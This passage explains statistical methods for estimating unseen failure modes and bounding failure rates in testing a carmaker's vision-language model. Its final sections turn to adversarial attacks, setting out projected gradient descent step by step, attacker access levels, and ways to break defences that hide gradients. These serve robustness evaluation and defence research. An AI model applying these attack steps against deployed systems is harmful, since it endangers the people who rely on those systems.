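The 6 percent is the chance that the next failure, not the next test, reveals a new failure mode. If the carmaker tested 10,000 frames to collect its 200 failures, the chance that the next test reveals a new mode (the discovery probability) is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent. The carmaker should expect to test about 830 more frames before it finds another mode.

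### A lower bound on the total

The number of undiscovered modes is harder to estimate than the chance of finding one. Suppose all the rare modes are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of modes that appear zero times, once (f₁) and twice (f₂) should then be roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. So λ is about 2f₂/f₁, and the number of unseen modes is about f₁/λ, or f₁²/(2f₂). For the carmaker, λ is about 2 × 6/12 = 1, so about 12 modes are missing.

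This is the reasoning behind the Chao1 estimator, which adds a small correction for sample size. If S is the number of modes found, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 0.995 × 12 ≈ 52

Rare modes are seldom equally common, and any variation among them makes the expected number of missing modes larger than the formula gives. Chao1 therefore estimates a lower bound on the total number of modes. The estimate is uncertain because f₁ and f₂ depend on chance. If three modes rather than six had appeared twice, the estimate would have been 64, and if 12 had, it would have been 46.

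The true total can also be far above the bound. Suppose 15 of the VLM's failure modes each account for 5 percent of failures, 22 for 1 percent each, and 300 for 0.01 percent each. In a sample of 200 failures, the carmaker should expect to see 40 modes, 12 of them once and six twice, as in the example. The Good–Turing estimate of 6 percent would be almost exactly right, but there would be 337 failure modes instead of 52.

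A somewhat larger sample wouldn't reveal the mistake. Böhme gives a formula for predicting how many new species (here, failure modes) further sampling will find. It predicts between seven and eight new modes in the next 200 failures, and a VLM with 337 modes would produce about eight. In the next 2,000 failures, it predicts 12 new modes, but the VLM would produce about 56. Errors like this are why ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the original sample size.

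Judge errors can also have a large effect, because an isolated mistake often looks like a failure mode that appeared once. If four of the 12 modes seen once are correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6 to 4 percent and the Chao1 estimate from 52 to 41 modes. The carmaker should therefore retest the modes seen once first, but it shouldn't add the retests to the counts, because they aren't random draws. The total also depends on how reviewers group failures into modes.

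All these estimates cover only the failure modes that the sampling method could have found. Böhme compares such a method to a net that doesn't trap species smaller than its mesh. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly says that an estimate from security testing applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

### Counting drives instead of failures

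Frames from the same drive are rarely independent. One deer beside the road could produce five failing frames within a second, and Chao1 would treat deer as a mode found five times, although the car met only one. A related estimator, Chao2, counts the drives on which each mode appeared. It is

S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

where m is the number of drives, Q₁ is the number of modes that appeared on exactly one drive, and Q₂ is the number that appeared on exactly two.

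Suppose the carmaker's 40 modes come from 20 independent drives, with 16 modes appearing on only one drive and eight on exactly two. Chao2 gives 40 + 0.95 × 256/16, or about 55 modes in total. The Good–Turing argument also works for drives. Leaving out one drive would lose an average of 16/20, or 0.8, modes, so the carmaker can expect roughly that many new modes from the next drive.

Chao2 also allows one test to reveal several failure modes. For example, a frame might belong to both "cyclist in fog" and "cyclist at dusk". Chao1 requires the reviewers to assign each failure to a single mode.

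### Comparing what two teams found

Capture–recapture is another method from ecology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see how many of those animals have marks. The carmaker can do the same with two teams that search independently. Suppose the first team finds 30 failure modes, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team's list then takes the place of planted failures. The first team found 18 of the 24 modes on it, or 75 percent, so the estimated total is

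30 × 24/18 = 40

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different modes, so the estimate leaves four undiscovered. A standard approximation of the 95 percent interval puts the total between 36, the number already found, and about 45.

That range doesn't allow for the possibility that both teams find the same modes easy. In the earlier example of a VLM with 30 broad failure modes and 30 narrow ones, suppose the first team finds 90 percent of the broad modes and 10 percent of the narrow ones, and the second finds 65 percent and 15 percent. On average, the first team finds 27 + 3 = 30 modes and the second finds 19.5 + 4.5 = 24. Both teams find 17.55 of the same broad modes and 0.45 of the same narrow ones, or 18 in total. These are the same figures as before, so the carmaker would again estimate that four modes remain, but the true number is 24.

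As with planted failures, the cause is that the second team's list contains mostly broad modes. Teams with the same training, simulator or judge are likely to share such habits, and their large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. It may not be possible to estimate the narrow modes separately here, because there is a 64 percent chance that the teams find none of the same ones, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

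The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on fog and the other on darkness, they will share few findings, and if reviewers miss three of the 18 shared modes because the teams described them differently, the estimate rises from 40 to 48. The carmaker should give both teams the same declared space and budget but different methods, and someone who doesn't know which team wrote which description should match the findings.

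### Why an adaptive search misleads the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each failure mode's chance of turning up stays constant throughout the search. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next test.

Suppose that after the first 200 failures, the carmaker tests two more frames for each of the 12 modes that have appeared once, and the VLM fails on all 24. No mode now has only one failure, so f₁ is zero and the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode drops from 6 percent to zero. But the extra tests only confirm that the 12 rare modes are real, and provide no information about modes the carmaker hasn't found.

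The problem is well known in fuzzing, which tests software by running large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzers are adaptive, meaning that they keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and change it further. Böhme ran AFL, an adaptive fuzzer, on a program for handling JPEG images and estimated how many paths through the program AFL could reach.

| Time | Inputs tested | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
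|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

After 24 hours, AFL had found an estimated 98 percent of the paths, with about 110 remaining. It found roughly 300 more by the end of the week. The estimate after 12 hours had been 18 percent higher than the final one, so the estimate fell and then rose.

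Adaptive behaviour can also cause sudden jumps in a search's coverage. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements and was predicted to reach 71.7 percent five minutes later. It actually reached 83.3 percent.

The time since the last new path, a simpler measure that AFL displays, was even less reliable. The discovery probability calculated from it sometimes changed by four orders of magnitude within seconds. The carmaker shouldn't conclude its search is complete just because it hasn't found a new failure mode for a while.

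Böhme also tested the estimators on six programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours each, and judged them reasonably accurate despite AFL's adaptive behaviour. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimated the remaining risk, because the probability of finding a particular error rises during an adaptive campaign. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level. The paper proposed two new classes of estimator to correct the bias.

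Researchers are still working on how to estimate saturation, the point at which a fuzzer has reached everything it can. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of the maximum coverage a fuzzer can reach. They describe a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, by Lee and Böhme, addresses a different flaw in earlier estimators, which wrongly treat the parts of a program as independent. An exact answer is unlikely to replace these estimates, because an efficient way to calculate exactly what a fuzzer can reach would solve the problem of software verification, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage*.

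The carmaker can avoid much of the bias by using its adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate what remains. It can also run the whole adaptive search many times, each from scratch with a new random seed, and use Chao2 with searches in place of drives. Tests within a search can then depend on one another, as long as the searches are independent. If 16 of the 40 modes each appear in only one of 20 searches, the next search should find about 0.8 new modes. Twenty searches would take 60 to 80 hours at the pace of those by Chaudhary and colleagues. The estimate would apply only to what that search method can find with that budget.

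These accuracy results come from conventional software, including Böhme's JPEG program, which handles images but isn't a trained model. They don't show how accurate the estimators would be for vision models or for red-teaming image generators. The stopping rule in *WM-Cov* comes closest among the methods described earlier, but it doesn't estimate how many failure modes remain.

The carmaker can check the estimators on its own data. If it has 2,000 failures from random frames, it can calculate the discovery probability from the first 200 and compare it with how often new modes appear soon afterwards. It can also apply Chao1 to a model with planted failures and see whether the estimate is close to the known total.

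### The rising cost of each discovery

Even if only a dozen failure modes remain, finding them may take far more work than finding the first 40. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that discovering steadily more bugs in the same amount of time required exponentially more machines. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

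Finding known bugs again was much easier, because doubling the number of machines halved the time needed. So even if the carmaker quickly finds every known failure mode again, it can't infer much about how soon it would find an unknown one.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the times recorded in real campaigns by the number of machines they wanted to represent. This assumes that the machines share their work perfectly. Real machines would do worse, so new discoveries probably require more machines than they estimated.

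A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose one failure mode affects one frame in 1,000, another affects one in 2,000, a third affects one in 4,000, and so on. Each time the carmaker doubles the number of frames it tests, it can expect to find about one more mode. If it has tested 10,000 frames so far, finding ten more modes would take about 10 million frames (10,000 × 2¹⁰). At the pace of Chaudhary and colleagues' searches, that would take roughly four years.

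The pattern can't continue forever if the number of failure modes is finite. It also applies only to more of the same search.

### Testing for failures in known regions

If testers already know where failures can occur, they can calculate how many random tests they need without estimating anything from rare findings. Chi, Turrini and colleagues developed such a method in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026). It applies to mathematical models with uncertain parameters, such as a model of a network protocol in which the rate of data loss is uncertain. For each safety or performance requirement, the researchers first worked out a region of parameter values that might violate it.

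Let qⱼ be the chance that one random draw lands in region j, and let wⱼ be a weight between 0 and 1 for how serious a violation there would be. The chance that k independent draws all miss the region is (1 − qⱼ)ᵏ. The expected undiscovered weight is therefore

Σ wⱼ(1 − qⱼ)ᵏ

The formula holds even if the regions overlap, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Testers can stop at the first k for which the result is below their chosen target.

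Suppose the carmaker knows of three regions with hit probabilities of 20, 5 and 1 percent and weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. After 100 draws, the expected undiscovered weight is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the rarest region. Reaching a target of 0.1 takes 161 draws. If all the weights were 1, the result would be the expected number of regions not yet hit, but it still would not be the probability that the VLM will fail.

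Chi and colleagues tested the method on ten systems with 28 requirements in total. With a target of 0.1 and all weights equal to 1, they needed only 9 to 13 draws per system, because each draw had roughly a 25 percent chance or more of revealing a violation of any given requirement. They had established those chances by drawing 256 sets of parameter values for each system and checking every requirement on each set with a model checker, a program that calculates a model's exact behaviour.

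A vision evaluator usually has no such list of regions, because the purpose of the search is to find where the model fails. The evaluator also lacks reliable hit probabilities and an exact judge, and may be unable to draw independent scenes from the distribution that matters. An unknown region adds nothing to the sum, so the result can be close to zero while many failure modes remain undiscovered. Chi and colleagues also note that testers who only want one violation of each requirement can search the known regions directly instead of sampling at random.

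The formula is still useful for planning tests when the targets are known. The carmaker could use it to estimate how many random frames it needs to hit every planted failure, or every condition on a list. If its 360 combinations of weather, light, hazard and distance were equally common, it would need about 2,100 random frames to bring the expected number of untested combinations down to one. It would need considerably more in practice, because some combinations are rare.

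## What a test run with no failures proves

Estimates based on repeated findings require at least some failures. If the carmaker tests its VLM on 3,000 random frames and the VLM gets every one right, there are no failures to sort into modes. The carmaker can still use the result to estimate an upper limit on how often the VLM fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose the VLM fails on a share p of all frames. One random frame passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent frames all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

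(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 frames with no failures, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Here, "95 percent confidence" means only that a VLM that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The probability that the VLM's true failure rate is below the bound also depends on what the carmaker knew before the test.

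At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a VLM that answers once a second could be wrong 3.6 times an hour. To show that it is wrong at most once in 1,000 hours, the carmaker would need about 10.8 million test frames without a wrong answer.

The bound on the overall failure rate also limits the share of frames that belong to failure modes. With the threshold at 60 percent, the VLM fails on at least six in ten frames in a failure mode. If such frames made up more than 1 in 600 of all frames, the overall failure rate would exceed 1 in 1,000. The carmaker can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the VLM's failure modes together cover less than 1 frame in 600, but it can't say how many failure modes there are.

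If the judge catches only 80 percent of failures, the carmaker has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 1 in 800. The rule doesn't apply if the carmaker finds failures, retrains the VLM on them and then finds none on the same 3,000 frames, because those frames are no longer a random sample for the new version.

### How many tests a claim needs

The same formula gives the number of tests to run. Kaur's preprint comes from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company, and its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand. Recalculating the sample sizes below gives the same figures as the preprint.

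| What a clean run should achieve | Risky model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift tenfold toward the acceptable model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The first row solves (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05 for n. The other two compare the risky model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. They use the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean run from the risky model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model:

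[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Here p₁ is the risky model's failure rate and p₀ is the acceptable model's. How small the ratio should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model seemed equally likely to be risky or acceptable before testing, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of at most 1/100.

When failures are rare enough, a clean run needs more tests than evaluators can carry out to be useful evidence. With at most 100,000 tests, a clean run can't double the odds in favor of the safer model if the risky one fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop enlarging the test and look for other kinds of evidence.

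Comparing two versions of a model also takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. The carmaker would need about 3,679 frames for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that retraining halved a 1 percent failure rate.

Kaur claims that with 520 tests and a risky rate of 1 percent, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure. But the risky model would fail about five times in 520 tests and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure also favours the acceptable model, by a factor of about seven. The clean run is stronger evidence in the same direction, so the comparison doesn't show that it outweighs a sign of danger.

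### When a clean search means little

Testers who choose their frames can't use a failure rate for random frames. Kaur replaces it with two probabilities. The first, q₁, is the chance that the whole search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ is the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. After n clean searches, the odds shift toward the acceptable model by a factor of

[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]ⁿ

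Suppose a week-long search finds failures in 90 percent of unsafe VLMs and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If an unsafe model fails on 1 frame in 1,000, random testing would need about 4,400 frames without a failure to shift the odds as much.

If the search also finds something in 85 percent of acceptable VLMs, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five clean results shift them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one clean result from the better kind of search. If the search is equally likely to find something in acceptable and unacceptable VLMs, a clean result is no evidence. For example, a search that allows large enough pixel changes would break almost any VLM, so if it fails to break one, that may just be luck.

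The carmaker can measure q₁ on a positive control, but a few runs leave it uncertain. If the search finds the planted failure in ten runs out of ten, the 95 percent lower limit on q₁ is 74 percent. With q₀ at 10 percent, one clean search then shifts the odds by a factor of about 3.5. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ instead, which understates the evidence.

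The n in this formula is the number of searches, not frames. Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if each test has the same chance of failing regardless of the other results. An adaptive search doesn't meet this condition because earlier results affect what it tests next. A tester who sees the VLM handle two foggy frames correctly may stop testing fog, and the next 998 frames will then provide no information about it. Each 1,000-query search by Chaudhary and colleagues therefore counts as one trial.

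Five searches that each start from scratch and find no failures count as five trials. With 95 percent confidence, the chance that another such search would find a failure is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 percent. This result does not directly bound the failure rate on the road.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found that four prompts produced at least one response that counted as harmful. The rate per prompt is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

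### Near-duplicate frames

Suppose the carmaker's 3,000 clean frames show only 120 scenes, each in 25 variants with slightly different light or camera positions. If the VLM handles one variant, it will probably handle the others, so the carmaker has less evidence than 3,000 separate scenes would provide.

The standard correction divides the number of tests by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants per scene and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scene. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. That leaves 882 effective frames, about 29 percent of the total, and raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.34 percent.

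Kaur describes this correction as a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each scene its own failure rate. For a clean run, the two differ noticeably. When failures are rare, the beta-binomial model counts 25 variants as

9 × (1/9 + 1/10 + … + 1/33) ≈ 12.3

independent frames. About 49 percent of the sample remains, and the bound is 0.20 percent. The design effect is harsher because it measures the extra spread in the number of failures, which isn't the same as the chance of seeing none.

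A more cautious evaluator can count only the scenes. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, took a similar approach with 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent, four for each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke a rule against making several calls in one message. Treating the runs as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.66 percent, but Huang counted the tasks and got 2.6 percent. Counting the carmaker's 120 scenes would give about 2.5 percent.

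A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to correlate, so the carmaker would have to estimate it from an older VLM that failed more often. Adding variants of a scene also has limited value. If ρ is 0.1, then by the design-effect formula even an unlimited number of variants of one scene provides no more information than ten independent frames.

### From test frames to the road

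To apply the rule of three to a different distribution from the one the frames came from, the carmaker must assume something about how the two are related.

One such assumption is that, within each condition, such as fog, the VLM fails as often on the road as in the tests, and that no condition is more than c times as common on the road as in the tests. The failure rate on the road is then at most c times the rate in the tests. If fog makes up 1 percent of the test frames but 20 percent of winter driving in Norway, and no other condition increases by a larger factor, c is 20. A bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate in the tests then becomes a bound of 2 percent for winter driving in Norway.

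If the test frames contain no snow, no value of c is large enough, so there is no bound. The carmaker could instead test each important condition separately. Testing 3,000 independent frames of snow with no failures would bound the failure rate in snow at 0.1 percent. If those frames came from a simulator, the carmaker would also have to show that the VLM responds to simulated snow as it does to real snow.

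Passing a second benchmark may not help. Kaur found that two public benchmarks of adversarial prompts differed from each other about as much as they differed from ordinary user queries. Neither could represent ordinary use, though they might resemble real attacks more closely.

### Reporting a clean run

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, which evaluators would fill in for each category of harm. The main entries might look like this for the carmaker, again with invented figures.

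| Entry | Carmaker's answer |
|---|---|
| Harm | Collision with a person in the lane |
| Procedure | Random scenes from fleet recordings |
| Trial unit | One frame, in groups of 25 from the same scene |
| Tests and failures | 3,000 frames, no failures |
| Correlation within a scene | 0.1, measured on last year's VLM |
| Upper bound, frames independent | 0.10% |
| Upper bound, allowing for clustering | 0.20% |
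| Detection rate on a positive control | 10 of 10 runs |
| Known differences from real driving | No snow, too little fog |

Under the template, evaluators should also report the smallest difference they designed the test to detect, which they must set in advance, and the results on reworded inputs and new kinds of attack. If the true failure rate may be too low for any practical test to detect, they should say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

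Developers already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests. None gave enough information to judge how much the tests depended on one another.

### Reaching rarer failures with fewer tests

Random sampling is very inefficient for rare failures. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1 percent takes 10 million tests.

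Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the tests, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose cyclists at dusk appear in 1 road frame in 1,000, and the carmaker puts them in half of its 1,000 simulated frames. Each failure on such a frame gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the VLM fails on 350 of the 500, these failures contribute an estimated 350 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.07 percentage points, to its overall failure rate. A random sample of the same size would contain about one frame with a cyclist at dusk.

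To make the correction, the carmaker must know how common each condition is on the road. The tests must also include every kind of scene on which the VLM can fail, because a failure that never appears in the tests adds nothing to the estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small language models with event rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

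Another method, splitting, approaches a rare failure in stages. The carmaker might simulate 1,000 drives and keep the 100 that come closest to hitting a cyclist. It then makes 1,000 varied copies of those, all at least as close as the farthest of the 100, and repeats the process. If 100 of the 1,000 drives in the fourth round are collisions, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the carmaker would have had a 67 percent chance of seeing no collisions in 4,000 random drives.

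In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) combined splitting with importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that perceives the road with a camera and a neural network. They estimated one failure every 1,250 miles in simulated highway traffic, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. They caution that which failure modes splitting finds depends on the number of samples and on how well the variation step moves between different kinds of scene.

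*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that splitting also outperformed importance sampling on its driving tests. Importance sampling tends to work better when a single moment causes the failure, but driving failures often build up over several moments.

Splitting needs a score that rises as a scene gets closer to failure. For collisions, the score can be based on distance to a cyclist, but many other failures have no obvious equivalent measure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, for a language model, calculating the ideal score requires solving the original estimation problem. Learning a score from data is also hard when the data contains few failures.

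Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, tried to learn the score from labelled failures of a handwritten-digit classifier. They altered each of 100 images a million times and found an average failure rate of about 4.03 in 1,000. The best versions of their method estimated between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while an older splitting method estimated 9.6. The accuracy is impressive, but the test is weak evidence about rare failures. Four in 1,000 isn't very rare, and the method used roughly 0.7 million queries, compared with a million for plain sampling.

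Huang, who also worked on SCARCE, points out that the method's statistical guarantee gives a lower bound on the failure rate, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is no more than 20 times the true rate, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 shows that the true rate is at least 1 in 200,000.

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Developers can use the result to decide what to fix first, but the probability of one sequence is only part of the total failure rate. If the search finds no failure, it puts no upper bound on that rate. Norden and colleagues add that probabilistic searches of this kind need a model of the system's inner workings, and that this model may not behave exactly like the real system.

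### Forecasting from near misses

A VLM can answer correctly and still come close to failing. If it gives "stop" a probability of 70 percent and "continue" 30 percent, it gets the frame right, but by a much smaller margin than if "continue" had 0.1 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used output probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples than they had tested.

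One study measured, for each prompt, the probability p that a language model would give a harmful output, and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p). It then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a larger sample.

Suppose the carmaker does this with the probability of a wrong answer. That probability is 0.01 percent for the worst frame in a typical hundred and 1 percent for the worst in a typical thousand. On this line, the worst frame's probability rises to its own square root with every tenfold increase in frames. The forecast is 10 percent for the worst of 10,000 frames, 32 percent for 100,000 and 56 percent for a million. The carmaker should therefore expect about one frame in a million on which the VLM is more likely than not to answer wrongly, although it has seen none.

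Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against prompts they had held back. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 in their misuse tests, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes in one set of tests, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

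These tests used only language models, and the larger samples came from the same source as the smaller ones. For the carmaker, the greatest danger is a kind of scene too rare to appear in the first thousand frames. If the ten highest scores all come from cyclists at dusk, the line shows only how errors on cyclists grow with the sample. A deer that the VLM always misses won't affect the forecast if it is missing from those frames.

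## What changes when an attacker chooses the images

A failure rate measured on random frames shows how often a model will fail if nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for the frames on which it fails, so a failure's rarity offers little protection if the attacker can find it quickly.

Random testing can miss a failure that an attacker can cause in one step. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image by a weight of +1 or −1, then adds the results. It answers "stop" if the total is above a threshold, and for one picture the total is 263 above it. If every number changes by 1, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 55 (the square root of 3,072). It falls by 263 or more, enough to change the answer, only about once in a million tries, so a tester who makes 100,000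 tries has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 1 in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls by 3,072, almost 12 times as much as necessary.

Real networks show the same gap. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, includes an ordinary classifier that correctly labels 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

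*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. An image therefore counts as a failure if even one permitted change makes the classifier get it wrong. The leaderboard ranks models separately on corruptions that can occur naturally, using average accuracy because nobody is choosing the worst corruption.

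Calculating robust accuracy exactly is generally impractical. For the usual limits on pixel changes, it is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method is fast in every case. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify some of those images.

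### Projected gradient descent step by step

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent. It starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and works as follows:

1. Change each pixel value by a small random amount, no larger than the limit ε.
2. Calculate the loss L, usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The loss rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer.
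3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the label is wrong or the attack has used its allotted number of steps.

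In symbols, each round replaces the picture xᵢ with

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Suppose one pixel value is originally 120, ε is 8 and α is 2. The value has to stay between 112 and 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way at the same time. It takes small steps because the gradient is only accurate close to the current picture.

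*Auto-ART*, a testing toolkit from 2026, defaults to these values of ε and α and to 100 steps, so an attack calculates 100 gradients for each picture. If the label is still correct after the last step, the tester knows only that this run failed. The attack may have stopped at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a picture that the model would mislabel exists elsewhere within the limit.

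### What the attacker knows and can change

The result of an attack depends on the threat model, including how much access the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With the most access, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate gradients. With less, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's scores for each possible answer. With the least, the attacker sees only the final answer.

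An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. For a picture with 3,072 values, that takes 3,073 queries per step, or about 307,000 for 100 steps. Some attacks need fewer queries, but a query limit can still stop an attacker who has only the scores. An attacker who sees only the label, such as "stop", has a harder task because the label doesn't show whether the last change helped. A query limit does nothing against someone who has a copy of the model, because that person can test pictures privately and show the car only the one that worked.

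The limit on the attacker's changes matters just as much. RobustBench uses two kinds of limit, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value, usually at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit. But the ℓ₂ limit allows some changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as changing one value by 0.5. A model that is robust under one limit may therefore not be robust under the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models under several limits for this reason.

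Neither limit covers an attacker who puts a poster beside the road. The poster changes a small part of the camera image by a large amount, and it has to keep working as the car approaches. Even if the VLM resists faint changes to every pixel, the carmaker still has to test it against posters separately.

The attacker's goal also affects how often attacks succeed. Making the VLM answer "continue" when it should stop is harder than making it give any wrong answer at all, since "slow down" would also count as wrong. A carmaker that reports only the success rate for "continue" should say so.

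### Defences that weak attacks made look strong

Gradient attacks made defences easy to test, but a defence can pass the test by making the gradient useless without removing the harmful pictures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the limits its developers had set.

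They found three ways in which a defence can hide the gradient, and each required a different attack:

- A step such as rounding makes the gradient zero or undefined. If the carmaker rounds pixel values to eight levels before the VLM reads them, a tiny change usually has no effect. The attacker can run the real system forwards but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step left the picture unchanged. The result is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps.
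- Randomness makes the gradient different each time. If the carmaker crops every frame at random, a change that works on one crop may fail on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many crops.
- Long chains of calculation make the gradient vanish or become enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

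The six completely broken defences, used on their own, kept between 0 and 9 percent accuracy. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the resulting images, did much better. One such classifier kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not invalidate its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a hidden gradient. One is that random sampling finds harmful pictures when the gradient attack doesn't. Another is that the attack still fails when it can change the picture without limit, since an unlimited attack should always succeed. The others are that a one-step attack works better than one with many steps, that an attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with access, and that raising the limit on changes to the picture doesn't raise the success rate. Researchers then began to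 treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic and colleagues (2022) objected that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem strong only because of a hidden gradient.

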